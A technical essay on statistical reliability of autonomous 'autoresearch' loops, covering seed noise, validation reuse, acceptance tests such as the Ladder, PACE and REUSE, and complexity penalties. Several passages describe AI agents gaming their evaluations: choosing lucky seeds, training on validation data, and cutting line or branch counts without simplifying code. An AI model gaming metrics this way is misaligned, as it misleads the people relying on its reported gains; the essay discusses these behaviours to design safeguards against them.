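The best score so far also becomes misleading. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 101 runs is on average about 2.5 standard deviations (the typical distance of a run from the average) better than the program's true score. The log shows steady progress even though the program is no better than it was at the start. This lucky record can also block real improvements, because a later edit that improves the true score by one standard deviation has only about a 7% chance of beating it.

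Rerunning the incumbent for every comparison stops the drift, but each useless edit then has an even chance of winning, so the loop keeps about 50 of every 100 useless edits. Zanolini and Le (2026) tried this in *Who Moved the Frontier?* on a small language model scored in bits per byte. A candidate that only renamed a variable beat a fresh run of the original in 8 of 20 comparisons.

Karpathy's launch chart shows 15 kept changes in 83 trials. If none of the 83 edits had any effect, the same calculation would give about four kept changes. So luck is unlikely to explain all 15, though it could easily explain a few.

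The size of the drift depends on the noise. Zanolini and Le measured a standard deviation of about 0.038 bits per byte, so 2.5 standard deviations would be 0.095, more than three times what Karpathy's agent gained overnight. Other set-ups are much less noisy. *Loopback Transformer* (2026) reports results from two training seeds for each of eight models with 191 million parameters. Each model's two losses differed by 0.0009 to 0.0090 nats per token, or roughly 0.0003 to 0.003 bits per byte at four bytes per token. Neither study used Karpathy's five-minute runs on an H100, so anyone running the loop has to measure the noise on their own machine.

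### Gains that disappeared

Some of the gains Karpathy's agent found did not reproduce in a later overnight session. A warm-up over the first 5% of training had helped before but no longer did. Setting the random seed to 137, the last change kept in the launch chart, didn't help either. Karpathy commented that "these things are fragile," as quoted in adlrocha's *Auto-research*.

The seed result is no surprise, but the warm-up is a standard technique that a person reading the diff would probably have approved. Its later failure doesn't prove that the first gain was luck, because other edits made in between may have removed the need for a warm-up. The keep rule can't distinguish a lucky gain from a real one that later edits made unnecessary.

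After 700 experiments, the developer Dean Sharon had six recorded improvements but no confidence in any of them, because the Autoresearch loop never estimates the noise in its results (*How I Built Eval Tools for Karpathy's Autoresearch*).

Agents also use later trials to build on false gains. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) examined the logs of eight agent runs on the nanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Of the results that the agents read as improvements, only 16% beat the best result so far in that run, but later experiments modified or extended 91%. Because the agents interpreted their own results, some of the errors may be due to poor judgement rather than noise.

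### Selection, repetition and adaptation

Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, separate three sources of false keeps. They need different remedies.

When a loop tests several candidates at once and keeps the best, the winning score can mislead because it usually reflects luck as well as quality. *MedForge-RSI* (2026), a study of a self-improving system for detecting faked medical images, got its best result, 87.0, from a single run of one configuration. Runs with two more seeds scored 76.5 and 74.5, and the average of all three, 79.3, was no better than that of a control that learned nothing. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) describes three modified coding agents that led their first comparisons. On new tasks their gains were −0.35, −0.39 and +4.10 percentage points, and even the largest did not pass the study's statistical test.

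Statisticians call this the winner's curse, and it affects a single candidate too if the loop looks only at those that passed. Suppose a candidate's true gain is *μ*, the measured gain varies around it with standard deviation *s*, and the loop keeps the candidate if the measured gain is at least *δ*. The average measured gain of the candidates it keeps is then

*μ* + *s* × φ(*z*) / (1 − Φ(*z*)), where *z* = (*δ* − *μ*) / *s*

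Here φ is the height of the standard normal curve at *z*, and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of *z*. The added term is always positive, so the logged gains are too large on average. At Zanolini and Le's noise level, a useless edit that passes a one-run comparison appears to gain 0.043 bits per byte.

The more edits an agent tests, the more likely it is to accept a useless one, even when each edit is tested on fresh data. If a test wrongly passes 5% of useless edits and the agent tries 100 of them, about five will pass, and the chance that at least one passes is over 99%.

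Adaptation comes from reusing the validation set. The agent sees which edits lowered `val_bpb` and proposes more like them. Some of those edits helped only on the validation text, so later candidates gradually fit its quirks. Ordinary statistical tests assume that nobody used the test data to design the candidate, but the agent has used it at every step.

In theory, testing many candidates on the same examples can produce much larger errors when each candidate can depend on earlier scores. Suppose someone fixes a list of 100 candidates in advance and measures their accuracy on 2,000 examples. With 95% probability, all 100 measurements are within 4.6 percentage points of the truth. For 1,000 candidates, the margin rises only to 5.1 points. If each candidate can instead depend on earlier scores, the worst-case error grows with the square root of the number of candidates, so ten times as many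 candidates can roughly triple it.

### A margin for noise

The remedy that takes the least compute is to require an improvement larger than the noise. Before the session, the controller runs the unedited program several times with different seeds and calculates the average and standard deviation of the scores. Five runs take 25 minutes of training. If the average is accurate, requiring a margin of 1.64 standard deviations lets through about 5% of useless edits.

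*Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026), which applies the loop to spacecraft control, measures seed noise on a fixed baseline in this way before it counts any gain as real.

A standard deviation estimated from five runs is typically off by about a third. An edit can also change how much scores vary between runs. Zanolini and Le's training recipes had standard deviations from 0.011 to 0.112 bits per byte. If a useless edit doubles the standard deviation, its chance of clearing a margin of 1.64 times the original standard deviation rises from 5% to about 21%. A loop that tests each candidate with a single run therefore tends to favour unstable training code.

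Some agents measure the noise without being told to. Prime Intellect, an AI company, ran about 100 agent sessions on a speedrun and gave the agents a noise estimate that was slightly too high. In 62 of them the agent measured the noise itself, and those sessions were concentrated at the top of the results. The measurement may not have caused the success, because better models may be more likely both to measure the noise and to score well. But a builder can have the controller measure the noise every time.

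### Running promising candidates again

A margin high enough to stop most false keeps also rejects many real gains. Rerunning only the promising candidates allows a stricter test at modest cost:

```
before the session:
    run the incumbent several times
    record the average score and the standard deviation (sd)

for each trial:
    run the candidate once
    if it beats the average by less than 1.64 sd: revert
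    run it four more times with new seeds
    if those four runs beat the average by at least 1 sd on average:
        keep it, and store the average of the four as the new record
    else: revert
```

The decision excludes the candidate's first score because the loop selected the candidate for having a good one. The space-autonomy agent likewise reports the average of the new runs instead of the best single run.

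The table compares three rules, assuming that the noise is normal and equal for all versions and that the controller knows the incumbent's true average:

| Rule | False keeps per 100 useless edits | Chance of keeping a real gain of 2 sd | Extra runs per 100 useless edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat one fresh run of the incumbent | 50 | 92% | 100 |
| Beat the average by 1.64 sd | 5 | 64% | A few, to measure the average |
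| Beat it by 1.64 sd, then pass four reruns | 0.1 | 62% | About 20, plus those |

The reruns remove nearly all the remaining false keeps and hardly any of the larger real gains. They take about 100 minutes of training over 100 trials. In practice the controller can only estimate the incumbent's average, so the results would be somewhat worse.

Small gains remain hard to detect. The third rule keeps only about 13% of improvements worth one standard deviation. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) compared coding agents and found that switching to a better model raised the score by 0.87 of the run-to-run standard deviation. Detecting a difference of that size takes about 21 runs. At five minutes per run, running each version 21 times takes three and a half hours, too long for an overnight loop to do for every edit. The loop can either ignore small gains or test several small edits together,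 at the risk of keeping some useless ones.

The controller should also choose the seeds, because an agent that controls them can search for a lucky one. Zanolini and Le describe ECDSA.Fail, a public contest to improve a circuit, in which the submitted circuit determined its own test inputs. Of 400 accepted submissions, 19 only drew new inputs, leaving the circuit unchanged. They recommend drawing the inputs after submission. For autoresearch, this means taking the seed out of `train.py` and having the controller supply it.

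### Comparing like with like

A paired comparison runs the candidate and the incumbent with the same seeds and takes the difference in their scores for each seed. If a seed is lucky for both versions, the luck cancels out. When each version's score has standard deviation *σ* and the two scores have correlation *ρ*, the standard deviation of the difference is *σ*√(2(1 − *ρ*)). This is 1.41*σ* for uncorrelated scores and 0.45*σ* for a correlation of 0.9. Pairing adds no runs if the controller has already run the incumbent on those seeds.

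Prime Intellect's results suggest that this can work well. In 42 of its sessions, the agent found that rerunning the same code with the same seed still changed the loss slightly, because GPU calculations aren't perfectly repeatable. These changes were much smaller than the variation between seeds.

However, one shared seed isn't enough. The *Loopback Transformer* study compared its new design with a standard model on three seeds and found loss differences of −0.0047, +0.0011 and −0.0064. The first seed alone would have suggested a small improvement, and the second a small regression. Autoresearch has this weakness because every run uses seed 42 unless the agent changes it, so an edit can improve the score on that seed without being better in general. Many edits, such as adding a layer, also change how the program uses its random numbers, and then the same seed no longer gives both versions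 the same randomness.

### The Ladder

More training runs reduce seed noise but not adaptation to the evaluation text, because every run is scored on the same text. A loop can limit this adaptation by showing the agent less about the scores.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) presents such a rule for machine-learning competitions, where entrants submit many times and see their scores on a public leaderboard. If a submission beats the entrant's previous best by more than a fixed step, the leaderboard shows the new score, rounded to a multiple of the step. Otherwise it shows the previous best again, so the entrant can't tell how far the submission fell short.

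Suppose the record is 0.980 and the step is 0.005. A candidate that scores 0.977 doesn't beat the record by enough, so the agent sees 0.980 again. A candidate that scores 0.9738 does, and the agent sees 0.975.

Updating the displayed best score only when a candidate beats it by a set step limits adaptation, because the agent gets specific information about the validation set only when it sets a new record. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and the step is 0.01, there can be only about 100 records, however many candidates the agent submits. For *k* submissions and *n* examples, Blum and Hardt proved that the error of the displayed best score grows no faster than (log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3). When the leaderboard shows every score, the error can grow as √(*k*/*n*), so 100 times as many submissions can make it ten times as large.

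Because the right step is hard to guess in advance, a second version of the Ladder calculates it from the data. It compares the new submission with the previous best on each example and requires an average gain of at least *s*/√*n*, where *s* is the standard deviation of those differences. This test is lenient, roughly equivalent to accepting a 15% error rate. Blum and Hardt call the test mainly heuristic, because adaptation breaks the usual statistical assumptions and they don't correct for repeated tests.

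Agents working in parallel weaken the protection if each has its own record. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so eight agents with separate records would need eight times as much data as one. A single shared record should avoid this.

The Ladder needs no extra computing, but it hides useful information. An agent that tries three learning rates and sees 0.980 each time can't tell which worked best. That would make it harder to do the step-by-step tuning that Karpathy listed among his agent's strengths.

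### The reusable holdout

In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) let the analyst see detailed results on one dataset but use a second, the holdout, only through an algorithm called Thresholdout. Thresholdout compares a candidate's results on the two datasets. If they are close, it reports only that they agree. If they differ by more than a threshold, the candidate has probably overfitted, and Thresholdout returns the holdout result with random noise added. The noise keeps the analyst from learning much about any single holdout example.

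When the training and holdout results agree, the analyst learns very little about the holdout data. The number of times the holdout can be checked therefore grows exponentially with its size, as long as the analyst overfits fewer times than a limit that grows with the square of its size. An analyst can reuse it almost indefinitely unless they keep overfitting.

This suits autoresearch better than the Ladder in one respect, because the agent could still see an exact `val_bpb` on ordinary validation text. The builder would need a second body of text as the holdout, an extra scoring run for each candidate and a counter that retires the holdout when its budget runs out. This holdout also has to be separate from the final one, which nobody uses until the search has ended.

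### PACE

A sequential test examines the evidence as it arrives and stops when the answer is clear. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) applies one to agents that rewrite their own prompts.

PACE tests the incumbent and the candidate on the same problems and ignores those that both get right or both get wrong. On each remaining problem, it bets that the candidate will win, starting with a balance of 1 and betting half of the balance each time. A win multiplies the balance by 1.5 and a loss halves it. PACE keeps the candidate as soon as the balance reaches 20. This takes eight wins with no losses (1.5⁸ ≈ 25.6) or 11 wins with two losses.

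If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the bet is fair or worse, so the stake doesn't grow on average. By a theorem of Jean Ville, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 times its starting value is then at most 1 in 20, however often anyone checks it. With an ordinary test at the 5% level, someone who checks after every problem and stops at the first good result will be wrong much more than 5% of the time.

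ZayxShawn tested PACE on small Qwen2.5 models, using 40 problems to choose edits and 120 others to check them. In one experiment, the models' answers varied from run to run and no large improvement was available. On grade-school mathematics problems, the ordinary rule kept 13 to 21 changes per run, of which 72–100% were false improvements, and the weakest model's accuracy fell by 4.9 percentage points. PACE kept fewer than one change per run, and accuracy stayed about the same.

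In another experiment, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction whose removal was a large, real improvement. PACE kept that change every time and kept no others, using about 18% fewer evaluations than the ordinary rule. When the harm was milder, PACE gained 14 points and the ordinary rule gained 18, because weak evidence didn't always reach PACE's threshold. A simpler paired test with a fixed number of problems did as well as PACE when the improvement was large. PACE's main benefit is that nobody has to choose that number in advance.

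The 5% limit applies to each candidate, so out of 100 useless candidates, up to five on average could still be kept. The theorem also doesn't cover adaptation to the 40 reused problems.

For autoresearch, each bet could be one pair of training runs with the same seed, one for the candidate and one for the incumbent. Eight straight wins would take 40 minutes if the controller had stored the incumbent's scores for those seeds, and 80 minutes otherwise. The controller could stop testing a candidate that loses its first few pairs. Even so, there is only time to test a few promising edits this way each night, not every edit.

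### REUSE

Sun and colleagues designed REUSE to control selection, repetition and adaptation together. With a chosen probability, such as 95%, every change it keeps during the whole search is a real improvement.

In each round, a language model proposes up to *K* candidates. REUSE compares them with the incumbent on a fixed evaluation set of *n* tasks, which it uses again in every round. The guarantee depends on two assumptions:

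- The evaluation set is a random sample of the tasks that matter, independent of the starting program, the development data and anything else that shapes the search.
- The agent learns nothing from the evaluation set except which candidates REUSE kept. It can see any scores it likes on separate development data.

Under these assumptions, two searches that start the same way and receive the same decisions will propose the same candidates. The evaluation set can influence the search only by changing the sequence of decisions, and the number of possible sequences is limited. REUSE treats every comparison that could arise under any of these sequences as a separate test and divides the permitted error among the tests.

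Suppose the search is in round *t* and has already kept *p* changes. The *p* rounds in which it kept something can fall in C(*t* − 1, *p*) ways, where C counts the possible selections, and in each of them it could have kept any of *K* candidates. If the permitted error for the whole search is *α*, each comparison gets

*δ* = *α* × *w* × *v* / (C(*t* − 1, *p*) × *K*^(*p*+1))

with *w* = 1/(*t*(*t* + 1)) and *v* = 1/((*p* + 1)(*p* + 2)). The weights *w* divide the error among rounds and deal with repetition, while *v* divides it among the possible numbers of kept changes. C(*t* − 1, *p*) × *K*^*p* counts the possible histories and deals with adaptation. The last factor of *K* deals with selection within the round.

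For pass-or-fail tasks, REUSE then uses a sign test. It counts the tasks that only one of the two versions passes and calculates how likely the candidate's number of wins would be if each of those tasks were a coin toss. By default, the test uses half of *δ*. REUSE uses the other half to calculate a lower limit on the candidate's improvement, which it adds to a running total for auditors.

With *α* = 0.05 and one candidate per round, round 1 has no history, so *δ* = 0.05 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.0125, and the sign test gets 0.00625. Eight straight wins meet that threshold, with a probability of 1/256 (about 0.0039), but seven don't, with a probability of about 0.0078.

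In round 100, if five changes have been kept, there are C(99, 5) = 71,523,144 possible histories of which earlier rounds produced them. The allowed error rate is divided by this count and multiplied by two weights, 1/10,100 for the round and 1/42 for the number of kept changes. The sign test's significance threshold is then about 8.2 × 10⁻¹⁶, so the candidate now needs 51 straight wins to pass.

Real candidates usually also fail some tasks that the current version passes. If the two versions disagree on 400 tasks, winning 232 and losing 168 is enough to accept the candidate in round 1. In round 100, after five kept changes, the candidate has to win 284 and lose only 116. A late improvement therefore has to be much larger, or the evaluation set has to be bigger.

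### The 200-round experiment

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on Covertype, a dataset for predicting the type of tree cover on a piece of land. A Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters proposed up to eight changes per round to a conventional machine-learning program. Each search lasted 200 rounds, and they ran 30 seeds with evaluation sets of 2,000 and 10,000 examples. They tested every kept change on 50,000 other examples and called it false if it brought no improvement on them.

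| Method | Final gain in points, *n* = 2,000 | Kept per run | False keeps in 30 runs | Final gain in points, *n* = 10,000 | Kept per run | False keeps in 30 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of *K* | 7.04 | 13.0 | 75 | 7.19 | 14.2 | 71 |
| Paired test at 5% per candidate | 6.45 | 6.4 | 4 | 7.23 | 8.1 | 3 |
| Same test, 5% divided over all 1,600 candidates | 2.35 | 1.3 | 0 | 6.90 | 6.5 | 0 |
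| REUSE | 7.02 | 3.2 | 0 | 7.19 | 5.9 | 0 |

Best of *K* kept the candidate with the largest gain on the evaluation set. With the smaller set, about one in five of the changes it kept were false improvements, and the larger set barely lowered that share. REUSE kept no false improvements and finished with almost the same accuracy. Sun and colleagues describe the 5% test as similar in spirit to PACE, but it uses a fixed sample and doesn't stop early.

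False keeps did little damage here. Best of *K* made 75 of them and still finished 0.02 points ahead of REUSE, because its real gains outweighed them. The worst change it kept lowered accuracy by 0.89 points. For someone who only wants the final program, the simple rule was nearly as good. False keeps matter more to someone who wants to know which changes worked, or who has to maintain a program full of useless ones.

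The comparison also favoured REUSE because it guided its proposals with 20,000 separate development examples, while the other methods got their feedback as scores on the evaluation set. REUSE tested a candidate on the evaluation set only if the candidate looked good on the development examples. In a later set of ten runs with the default settings, it ran such a test about four times in 200 rounds. Because *t* counts only the rounds that use the evaluation set, REUSE never came near the 51-win threshold.

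A version that used the evaluation set in every round also made no false keeps, but it kept only 1.0 change per run with 2,000 examples and 3.3 with 10,000. Much of the success therefore depended on having good development data. The final test still helped when Sun and colleagues cut the development data to 500 examples and loosened the screening. REUSE rejected all nine useless candidates that reached it. Without the test, the search made six false keeps in ten runs.

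### Using REUSE with autoresearch

Autoresearch breaks the second assumption, because the agent sees `val_bpb` after every trial. A builder could split the validation text into two parts. The agent would see its score on the first part, and the controller would use the second only to decide whether to keep a candidate that looked good on the first. The text has about 21 million tokens, which is probably enough for both parts. The agent would need to learn nothing about the second part beyond whether a candidate was kept, so error messages and logs could not reveal anything else about it.

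The test uses pass or fail results, so it would need adapting for bits per byte. The controller could count the documents on which each model does better, treating documents as the tasks because neighbouring tokens aren't independent. But a candidate could do slightly better on most documents and so much worse on a few that its average is worse. REUSE has a version for averages, but it needs scores with fixed limits, and the loss on a document has no upper limit unless the builder sets one.

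Seed noise is a bigger obstacle. If a lucky seed produces a model that really does predict unseen text better, REUSE would be right to accept that model. But an autoresearch user wants a better training program, and the next run of the same program may be no better than the incumbent. The statistical framework can account for seed noise if each task includes a new training run. The eight straight wins in round 1 would then require at least eight new runs of the candidate, and the 51 straight wins in round 100 would take more than four hours for one candidate. For autoresearch, it makes more sense to handle seed noise by rerunning candidates and to use REUSE, if at all, to protect the validation text.

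### How much reused benchmarks overfit

The theory describes the worst case, and real searches often do much better. Blum and Hardt replayed 1,785 submissions by 200 teams to a competition on the contest website Kaggle. The public leaderboard used 3,600 examples and the final ranking used 8,400 others. The public scores showed little overfitting, and the Ladder produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle's ordinary leaderboard.

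The reason they suggest is that an analyst who uses the score only to check whether the latest version is well above the previous best is in effect already following the Ladder rule. An autoresearch agent partly does this, but it also sees the exact scores of failed edits and can use them to choose its next edit.

Sun and colleagues' results are consistent with this. With 2,000 examples, the measured final gain from best of *K* was 0.43 points higher than the real gain of 7.04. With 10,000 examples, the gap fell to 0.15 points. They also note that studies of reused benchmarks often find less overfitting than worst-case theory predicts. One possible reason is that useful programs tend to have short descriptions, which leave little room for memorising a test set. The next section covers the evidence for this.

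*The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a less reassuring analysis of MLE-bench, which tests agents on past Kaggle competitions. The agents submitted the version with the best validation score. Choosing the version with the best test score instead would have raised the share of attempts that won a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points. This gap overstates the harm from overfitting, because the version with the best test score is partly lucky on the test. But it shows that agents relying on the validation score often chose the wrong version from a set of good ones.

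For autoresearch, seed noise is probably a more urgent problem than overfitting the validation set. Its validation text is thousands of times larger than the evaluation sets in these experiments, at least in tokens, while each candidate gets only one training run. Karpathy acknowledged the overfitting risk, according to adlrocha, but the failures he reported involved a warm-up and a random seed. A few repeated runs might have caught both.

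## Penalising complexity

Later edits build on every edit the loop keeps, including useless ones. With one run per trial, about four of every 100 useless edits get through by luck. If each of those four adds 20 lines, a night with 100 useless edits adds about 80 lines to `train.py`, which started with about 630. Real but tiny improvements add code too. After a few nights, a reviewer may no longer be able to tell which parts of the file matter. A complexity penalty slows this growth by requiring a longer program to score better than a shorter one.

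Extra code also makes the agent's work harder. *The Order Is the Guarantee* (2026), which studies automatic code deletion, points out that redundant code gives future agents more program states to reason about. *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* (2026) cites research in which agents used more tokens and revisited more files when the code was harder to follow.

### Turning the simplicity rule into a formula

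`program.md` contains a "simplicity criterion", which begins "All else being equal, simpler is better." It tells the agent to weigh the size of an improvement against the complexity it adds, and gives three examples:

- A gain of 0.001 in `val_bpb` that adds 20 lines of "hacky" code is probably not worth keeping.
- The same gain from deleting code is definitely worth keeping.
- A change that leaves the score about the same but makes the code much simpler is worth keeping.

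The third example conflicts with the loop's main rule, which is to revert any candidate that doesn't lower the score. The agent has to decide which instruction to follow.

Verdent, an AI coding company, calls the approach "a research philosophy, not an algorithm". To make it an algorithm, let *g* be the gain in bits per byte, *n* the number of lines added (negative for a deletion), *λ* the price of a line and *m* the margin for noise. The controller keeps a candidate if

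*g* − *λ* × *n* > *m*

If the gain of 0.001 bits per byte in the first example is just too small to justify 20 added lines, then *λ* = 0.001 / 20 = 0.00005 bits per byte per line. This figure is rough because the example is qualified with "probably", and because 20 tidy lines may deserve a smaller penalty than 20 hacky ones.

A weighted penalty like this is one of three common designs. A tie-break keeps any gain larger than the margin and, when two scores are within the margin of each other, keeps the shorter program. A hard cap keeps any gain larger than the margin as long as the file stays under a fixed length. The table applies all three to a 690-line incumbent, with a margin of 0.0005 and a cap of 700 lines:

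| Edit | Gain | Lines | Weighted penalty | Tie-break | Hard cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special treatment for one layer | 0.0010 | +20 | 0.0010 − 0.0010 = 0, revert | Keep | 710 lines, revert |
| New learning-rate schedule | 0.0030 | +8 | 0.0030 − 0.0004 = 0.0026, keep | Keep | 698 lines, keep |
| Deletion of an old option | −0.0002 | −30 | −0.0002 + 0.0015 = 0.0013, keep | Keep | No gain, revert |

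The weighted penalty is the only design that rejects the first edit because it adds too much complexity for the score it gains. The cap rejects the edit because the file is already close to the size limit, and would have accepted the same edit earlier in the night.

But the weighted penalty also lets the loop trade performance for shorter code. Deleting 100 lines improves the penalised score by 0.005, so the loop would accept a deletion that made the benchmark score almost 0.0045 worse. Five such deletions could undo most of the 0.028 that Karpathy's agent gained overnight. A tie-break can also let performance decline, but more slowly, because each deletion can worsen the score by at most 0.0005. In both cases, the controller can prevent this gradual decline by comparing the score after each deletion with the best average score so far as well as with the incumbent's.

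The penalty per line in Karpathy's example is also quite low. A gain of 0.028 offsets the penalty for more than 560 added lines, so an agent could nearly double the length of `train.py` in a night and still satisfy the formula. The penalty has no effect on many of his agent's edits, including the change of random seed, because they only changed an existing setting and added no lines.

For autoresearch, a tie-break combined with a generous cap seems the best choice. Neither requires converting lines into bits, and the tie-break allows small deletions that the formula would block. With the margin above, the formula rejects deletions of up to 10 lines that leave the score unchanged, and with a margin of 0.005, it rejects such deletions of up to 100 lines. That is too strict, because a deletion only has to leave the score about as good.

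### Hard caps in practice

The agents in the Carnegie Mellon study had to meet Parameter Golf's 16-megabyte limit. This is a hard cap, so entrants have no reason to stay far below it. *Record: val_bpb=0.978 BPB*, by lukacf, describes an entry produced by an autonomous research system that took up 15.51 megabytes, or 97% of the limit.

This 16-megabyte cap mainly limits the size of the model. At 40 characters a line, a 630-line program takes about 25 kilobytes, less than 0.2% of the cap, so someone who wants readable code needs a separate limit on the code. A small file also doesn't guarantee a valid score. For example, lukacf's entry uses test-time training, in which a model keeps learning during evaluation, and the entry's title describes that training as "leaky".

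Caps suit requirements that have a natural threshold. In *Autoresearch, Claude and Constrained Optimization*, Smith (2026) had Claude Code improve a file-compression program, scored by total compressed size. Each candidate also had to restore every file exactly and take no more than 300 seconds for compression or for decompression. Exact restoration is pass-or-fail, and with a time limit Smith did not have to decide how many bytes a second was worth. Program length has no natural threshold, so any cap on lines is somewhat arbitrary.

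### Bloat and description length

Penalising length predates language models. Researchers in genetic programming, a form of evolutionary program search, found that programs often kept growing after they had stopped improving, a problem they call bloat. One explanation is that code with no effect can go almost anywhere, so a useful program has many more long versions than short ones, and random changes that preserve its score tend to make it longer. The standard remedy, parsimony pressure, subtracts an amount proportional to a program's size from its score, as the formula above does.

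A second source is the minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978. It measures a program and its errors in the same unit, bits, and prefers the program with the smallest total:

length of the program + length of the data when encoded with the program's help

Under this principle, nobody has to choose *λ*. An edit is worth keeping if it shortens the encoded data by more bits than it adds to the program. Autoresearch's validation text has about 21 million tokens, or 84 million bytes at four bytes per token, so a gain of 0.001 bits per byte saves 84,000 bits. Twenty lines of 40 characters take up 6,400 bits. The edit that Karpathy would probably reject therefore saves about 13 times as many bits as it adds, and the penalty per line falls from 0.00005 to about 0.000004 bits per byte.

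The gap suggests that Karpathy's rule mostly penalises the extra work of reading and maintaining code. Twenty lines are too few to store the details of such a large text. The gain might still come from a lucky seed, but repeated runs are the way to check that.

On a small benchmark, the principle is much stricter. A memorised six-digit verse number, like those in the Codex solutions that Askarbekuly and colleagues examined, takes about 20 bits to store and helps with only one or a few answers, so it saves little or nothing overall. Such numbers would add little to a penalty on lines, because dozens of them fit on a few long lines.

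### How agents' code degrades

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) measures how code changes as agents repeatedly edit it. The benchmark has 36 programming problems with 196 checkpoints in total. At each checkpoint, the agent receives a new specification and has to extend its own earlier code without access to the tests or the previous conversation. In one problem, the agent builds a tool for searching Python files and later has to add support for other languages.

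They track two kinds of decay. Verbosity is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 wasteful patterns. Erosion is the share of the program's complexity that sits in functions that are already complicated. Each function has a weight of

cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

where cyclomatic complexity is the number of independent paths through the function, roughly its number of branches plus one. Erosion is the share of the total weight in functions with a complexity above 10. If a program has a 100-line function with a complexity of 20 and a 25-line function with a complexity of 4, their weights are 200 and 20, and erosion is 200 / 220, or 91%.

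Across 15 models, erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. Claude Opus 4.7 expanded the main function of one program from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, partly by writing near-identical branches for seven options instead of one shared helper. By comparison, erosion rose in 53% of the 473 Python repositories on GitHub whose histories Orlanski and colleagues examined.

These figures probably overstate the problem for autoresearch. Every checkpoint in *SlopCodeBench* requires a new feature, so some growth is unavoidable, and the benchmark has no controller to reject bad edits. But its problems have only three to eight checkpoints, while an overnight loop can keep 15 or 20 edits.

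The more direct evidence on the simplicity rule comes from a test of prompts. Orlanski and colleagues gave three models an "anti-slop" prompt, which lists the kinds of verbose and over-engineered code to avoid. The table compares it with a plain prompt:

| Model | Prompt | Erosion | Verbosity | Checkpoints passed | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Codex | Plain | 0.64 | 0.46 | 11.2% | $0.66 |
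| GPT 5.3 Codex | Anti-slop | 0.42 | 0.31 | 11.2% | $0.73 |
| GPT 5.4 | Plain | 0.51 | 0.33 | 10.7% | $0.72 |
| GPT 5.4 | Anti-slop | 0.28 | 0.24 | 9.2% | $0.90 |
| GPT 5.5 | Plain | 0.49 | 0.32 | 14.8% | $1.51 |
| GPT 5.5 | Anti-slop | 0.21 | 0.21 | 9.2% | $1.68 |

The prompt made the code much cleaner on average, mostly because the agents' first versions were cleaner. It generally didn't slow the decay from one checkpoint to the next, and only GPT 5.4's code improved between the first checkpoint and the last. In autoresearch the agent starts from Karpathy's file instead of an empty folder, so a prompt that mainly improves the first version may help less there.

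### Short descriptions and overfitting

If complexity lets a program fit the quirks of its validation set, a result that can be described very briefly should be less likely to overfit. Bertran, Roth and Wu tested this in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) by having a Claude Opus agent run a loop much like autoresearch on eight tasks, ranging from predicting incomes to language modelling. The agent's prompt called the score "the ONLY metric" and had no simplicity rule.

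Whenever the agent set a new record, a second agent summarised the winning strategy in at most 32 or 64 tokens. A fresh agent then wrote and trained a new program from the summary and the training data alone. One summary of an image classifier listed the type and size of the network, the optimiser and its settings, and the batch size. A summary this short can hold little information about the quirks of a validation set, so a gain that depended on them should disappear.

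In 38 of 41 cases, the program written from a 32-token summary came within 5% of the original's validation score or beat it. Agents given a blank summary only reached about the level of the original agent's first attempt, so the summaries carried useful information.

Bertran and colleagues then tried to make the agents overfit. They gave them the validation data, told them to maximise the validation score above all else and, for several tasks, shrank the validation set or mislabelled some of the examples. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10% better than the score on a holdout that the agents never saw. The programs, this time rewritten from 128-token summaries, fell short of the validation score at all 38 of these checkpoints and at six of the other 64.

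The test is good at catching gross cheating, which in this experiment meant training on the validation data, but it is too coarse for ordinary autoresearch gains. For a model that scores about 1.0 bits per byte, a 5% tolerance is about 0.05 bits per byte. That is nearly twice what Karpathy's agent gained in a night, so a rewritten program could lose that entire gain and still pass.

The mathematical guarantee is weaker still. For summaries of at most *B* tokens from a vocabulary of *V* and a validation set of *n* examples, the rewritten program's true accuracy is, with 95% probability, within

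√(((*B* + 1) ln *V* + ln 40) / 2*n*)

of its validation accuracy. With 32 tokens, a vocabulary of 100,000 and 5,000 examples, that is about 20 percentage points. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that the limit is loose, because it treats every possible string of tokens as equally likely.

The study also measures the length of a strategy's description, not the length of its code. A tidy program and a bloated one can have the same 32-token summary. Since the agents' ordinary results held up without any simplicity rule, the study gives little reason to penalise extra lines of code to prevent overfitting. The main reason for a penalty is to keep the code reviewable.

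At the end of a session, a fresh agent could rewrite `train.py` from the original file and a short summary of the changes that improved the score. If the rewritten program scores as well as the bloated one over several runs, it can replace it.

Bertran and colleagues ran a second experiment that is relevant to the Ladder, Blum and Hardt's rule for hiding scores. The agent learned only whether each candidate had beaten the best so far. On all eight tasks, it did as well on the holdout as an agent that saw exact scores. Hiding the scores of failed edits may therefore harm an agent's performance less than the argument about step-by-step tuning implies.

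### How a penalty can fail

An agent can reduce a file's line count without making the code simpler, by putting several statements on one line or deleting helpful comments. *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* partly addresses this by running a standard formatter first and leaving out comments and blank lines. It also combines the line count with three other measures: cyclomatic complexity, cognitive complexity (which penalises nested branches more heavily) and Halstead volume (which depends on the number and variety of symbols in the code). It then multiplies simplicity by the share of tests passed, so a very short program that does nothing scores zero.

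Branches may be a better measure than lines. *Which Alert Removals are Beneficial?* (2026) suggests this as a possible explanation for some of its findings on code clean-ups, but had too few cases to test it. Agents can game branch counts too. If an agent splits the 100-line function from the earlier example into four 25-line functions with a complexity of 5 each, erosion falls from 91% to zero. The split might make the code clearer, or it might just spread the same convoluted logic across four functions.

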